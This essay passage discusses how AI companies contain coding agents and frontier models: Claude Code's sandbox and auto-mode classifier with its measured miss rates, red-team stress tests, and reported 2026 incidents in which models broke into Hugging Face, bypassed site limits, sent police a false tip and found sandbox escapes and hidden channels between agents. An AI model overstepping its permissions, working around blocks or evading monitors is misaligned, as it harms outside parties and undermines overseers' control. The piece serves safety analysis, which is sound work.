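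Updating limits after a failure works better when the harm takes longer. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an update the next day could only have helped other customers. Someone who needs a model's help through a long weapons project has to keep a jailbreak working, so a company that closes it within days could still interrupt the project. Closing it would help much less against a request that needs only one answer.

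### A boundary around a coding agent

Weapons filters affect very few conversations. A coding agent is harder to limit, because the commands that could destroy a project are often the ones a programmer needs. Claude Code offers both a boundary fixed in advance and a classifier that evaluates each action.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox that limits what an agent's commands can do. Commands inside it can change files only in the project's directory. Their network traffic goes through a relay program, outside the sandbox, that connects only to approved addresses and prompts the user to approve new ones. Both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send the user's secret keys to an attacker without the network limit, and could tamper with the system to gain network access without the file limit. The operating system enforces the limits, so they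 also apply to any script that a command starts.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. The user doesn't have to approve each command, because the sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do.

The sandbox might still not have saved PocketOS. If the developers had approved Railway's address so that the agent could do its normal work, a deletion sent to the same address would have gone through. The web version of Claude Code deals with this problem for git, the usual tool for storing versions of code, by keeping the real credentials outside the sandbox so that the agent never has them. A separate program there checks each request, including whether it goes to the right branch of the project, and only then attaches the token.

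The sandbox has gaps as well. Users had to switch it on when it came out, as they do with Supabase's read-only mode. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the built-in version restricts only shell commands, while Claude Code's own file tools and any connected servers run outside it. Putting the whole program in a container or virtual machine closes that gap, but an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read.

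### Judging each action

Many users never set up a boundary and soon stopped reading the permission prompts. Anthropic found that they approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic intended its classifier, auto mode, for these users.

Auto mode doesn't check everything. Tools that only read files run freely, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Other actions go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully about the actions that the first has flagged, and can let them through. Anthropic measured both:

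| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage of Anthropic's auto mode can only overturn the first stage's blocks, so it reduces false blocks but lets more hazards through. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both. Anthropic chose to use both stages so that people would leave auto mode switched on.

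A 17% miss rate is high for a safety floor. An agent that tried ten dangerous actions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, if the attempts were independent. The 17% estimate is also imprecise because it comes from about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of important infrastructure.

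In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier may treat the request as permission. Anthropic hides the agent's messages and tool results from the classifier to keep the agent from persuading it. This precaution is sensible because a false note about an administrator's approval easily misled the judges in Ray's tests.

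Anthropic set auto mode's rules partly in advance and partly by learning from failures. It wrote more than twenty categories of forbidden action and tuned the classifier using examples of its own models' mistakes. In its incident log, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic's staff encountered these failures first, so customers received rules that already reflected them.

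### Better than a tired person

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

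The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so a developer with a live database might be more careful. But real users also approve almost everything. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

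Companies can also learn from failures found through simulated attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted invented attacks into recordings of coding sessions and shared with Anthropic those that got past auto mode's classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the code it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again on attacks it had withheld. The classifier then caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the withheld attacks are more valuable because they suggest that the fixes work on new cases.

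Results can look much worse on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. The test deliberately placed forbidden targets next to permitted ones. Some of the misses were actions that never reached the classifier. Among actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%. Both the 81% and the 17% depend on how the cases were chosen, so neither is the "true" miss rate.

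Since then, Anthropic has designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognise these actions, but it no longer has to infer whether the user consented. Companies can add their own rules of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

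### The incidents of 2026

Both systems protect customers. The failures that changed the companies' own research happened before release, while they were training and testing new models.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each type of task to decide whether it could safely resume. It wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

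On 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing its own records and found cases in which Claude may have reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day. The earliest cases dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. In one case, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), another company's test environment had internet access because it was misconfigured.

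On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October. It said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had removed live internet access during training for all frontier models (its most advanced ones).

Anthropic then widened its review beyond cybersecurity. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises Anthropic's 9 October report that Claude models had submitted real forms, used a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, and reached public data that normally costs money. Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, and the model usually worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm minimal but cut off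 live internet access for all internal evaluations, a restriction that had previously covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests.

Written instructions can fail when they leave out an action nobody anticipated. Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but nobody had thought to include submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, more than two months after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A ban on internet access would have prevented the tip without anyone having to think of forms.

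### Why the companies did not rely on more training

Both companies also changed how they train their models. Anthropic is removing or fixing training exercises that reward a model for getting around restrictions, and extending its safety training from coding to web search and computer use. But The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports the company's view that such training may not be enough by itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly explains that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully depend on *alignment*, a model's tendency to behave as its makers intend.

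In September, Anthropic identified two recurring problems in the cybersecurity cases. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model trained never to attack real systems can still attack one it mistakes for a simulation. The agent that mistook a production database for a test one made the same kind of error. A model's beliefs about where it is matter much less if its network has no route to the outside.

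Models are supposed to fail during training, so training has to happen on machines the company can reset, not on somebody else's server. OpenAI therefore built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages in which models can practise browsing and using applications. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI believes neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet.

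The restriction on web access would be a much bigger drawback in a finished product, since an agent that books travel or looks things up has to reach real websites. Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access for customers. OpenAI describes a gradual shift, in which isolation matters most during training, and alignment and product controls matter more as a model gets wider access. So companies rely most on the model's behaviour when the most people depend on it, but any evidence they have about that behaviour comes mostly from when the model was confined.

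### Testing the boundary

In several of these incidents, people believed in a boundary that had a hole in it. OpenAI now requires the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*. To test this, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models look for ways out. The models found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, but they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape from virtual machines, and a hidden way for agents on separate machines to communicate. OpenAI fixed weaknesses in its own systems and contributed fixes to widely used open-source software.

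OpenAI arranged these first failures itself, under observation, and they can't rule out other weaknesses. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI admitted that complete isolation isn't feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, and that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

For that reason OpenAI also watches what happens inside. In September, its monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into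 Hugging Face. The September alert is better evidence, since OpenAI's engineers already knew about the July incident when they built the new monitors. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in the company's tests, but that result calls for the same caution because the company built the tools in response to those cases.

Monitoring helps only if someone can stop the model. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, OpenAI's central system for stopping models. Before a model produces output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has halted the job. A halt can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software stores each permission for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the models stop until it works again.

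Control Room fails closed, halting the experiment under uncertainty, whereas Auto GCAS does nothing. They differ because an unnecessary pull-up can hurt a pilot, while an unnecessary halt only delays an experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar choice on a smaller scale. When a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

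Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that going further and physically separating data centres from the internet would add enough security to be worthwhile. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his point that this would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world.

Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. Anthropic will keep its restriction until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and OpenAI will keep its own until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't said which improvements would be enough, so if it later loosens the limit, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because of evidence or because of the drawbacks of keeping the limit.

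### Learning from limited use

Companies also argue for releasing AI in stages and learning from each one, an approach known as *iterative deployment*. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* argues that real-world feedback makes a product safer and more helpful. Anthropic followed this approach with Claude Code's auto mode, which it first released as a research preview for teams and made a default for individual and team plans only after months of testing.

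The best argument for this approach is that designers miss things. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example involving ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser on the user's behalf. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had early access to the system and also tested the released version. Its experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. When they combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's own checks had not prevented this, but testers working with the company reported it.

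A small release limits how many users the first failure can hurt, and the company can withdraw the product afterwards, but a single failure could still be catastrophic if one of a hundred users gets a working method for making a pathogen. ASL-3 offers a way to learn from use without taking that risk. Anthropic put the safeguards into service before it was sure the model was dangerous, and expected that running them would uncover unexpected problems. The failures it could learn from this way were mostly false blocks and jailbreaks on a model that might not have been dangerous.

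The 2026 incidents weaken the case in another way. Staged release assumes that a company can first test a model privately without putting outsiders at risk, but in these incidents testing affected Hugging Face, a university and the Philadelphia police. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first and delay others, and that they have paused some training but not stopped developing stronger models. Releasing to partners first does not prevent harm that occurs before release.

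Staged release also depends on someone finding the failures at each stage. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, for an independent investigation of the cybersecurity cases. The agreement let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. An investigation like this can find failures that the company's own monitoring missed, but only after they have happened.
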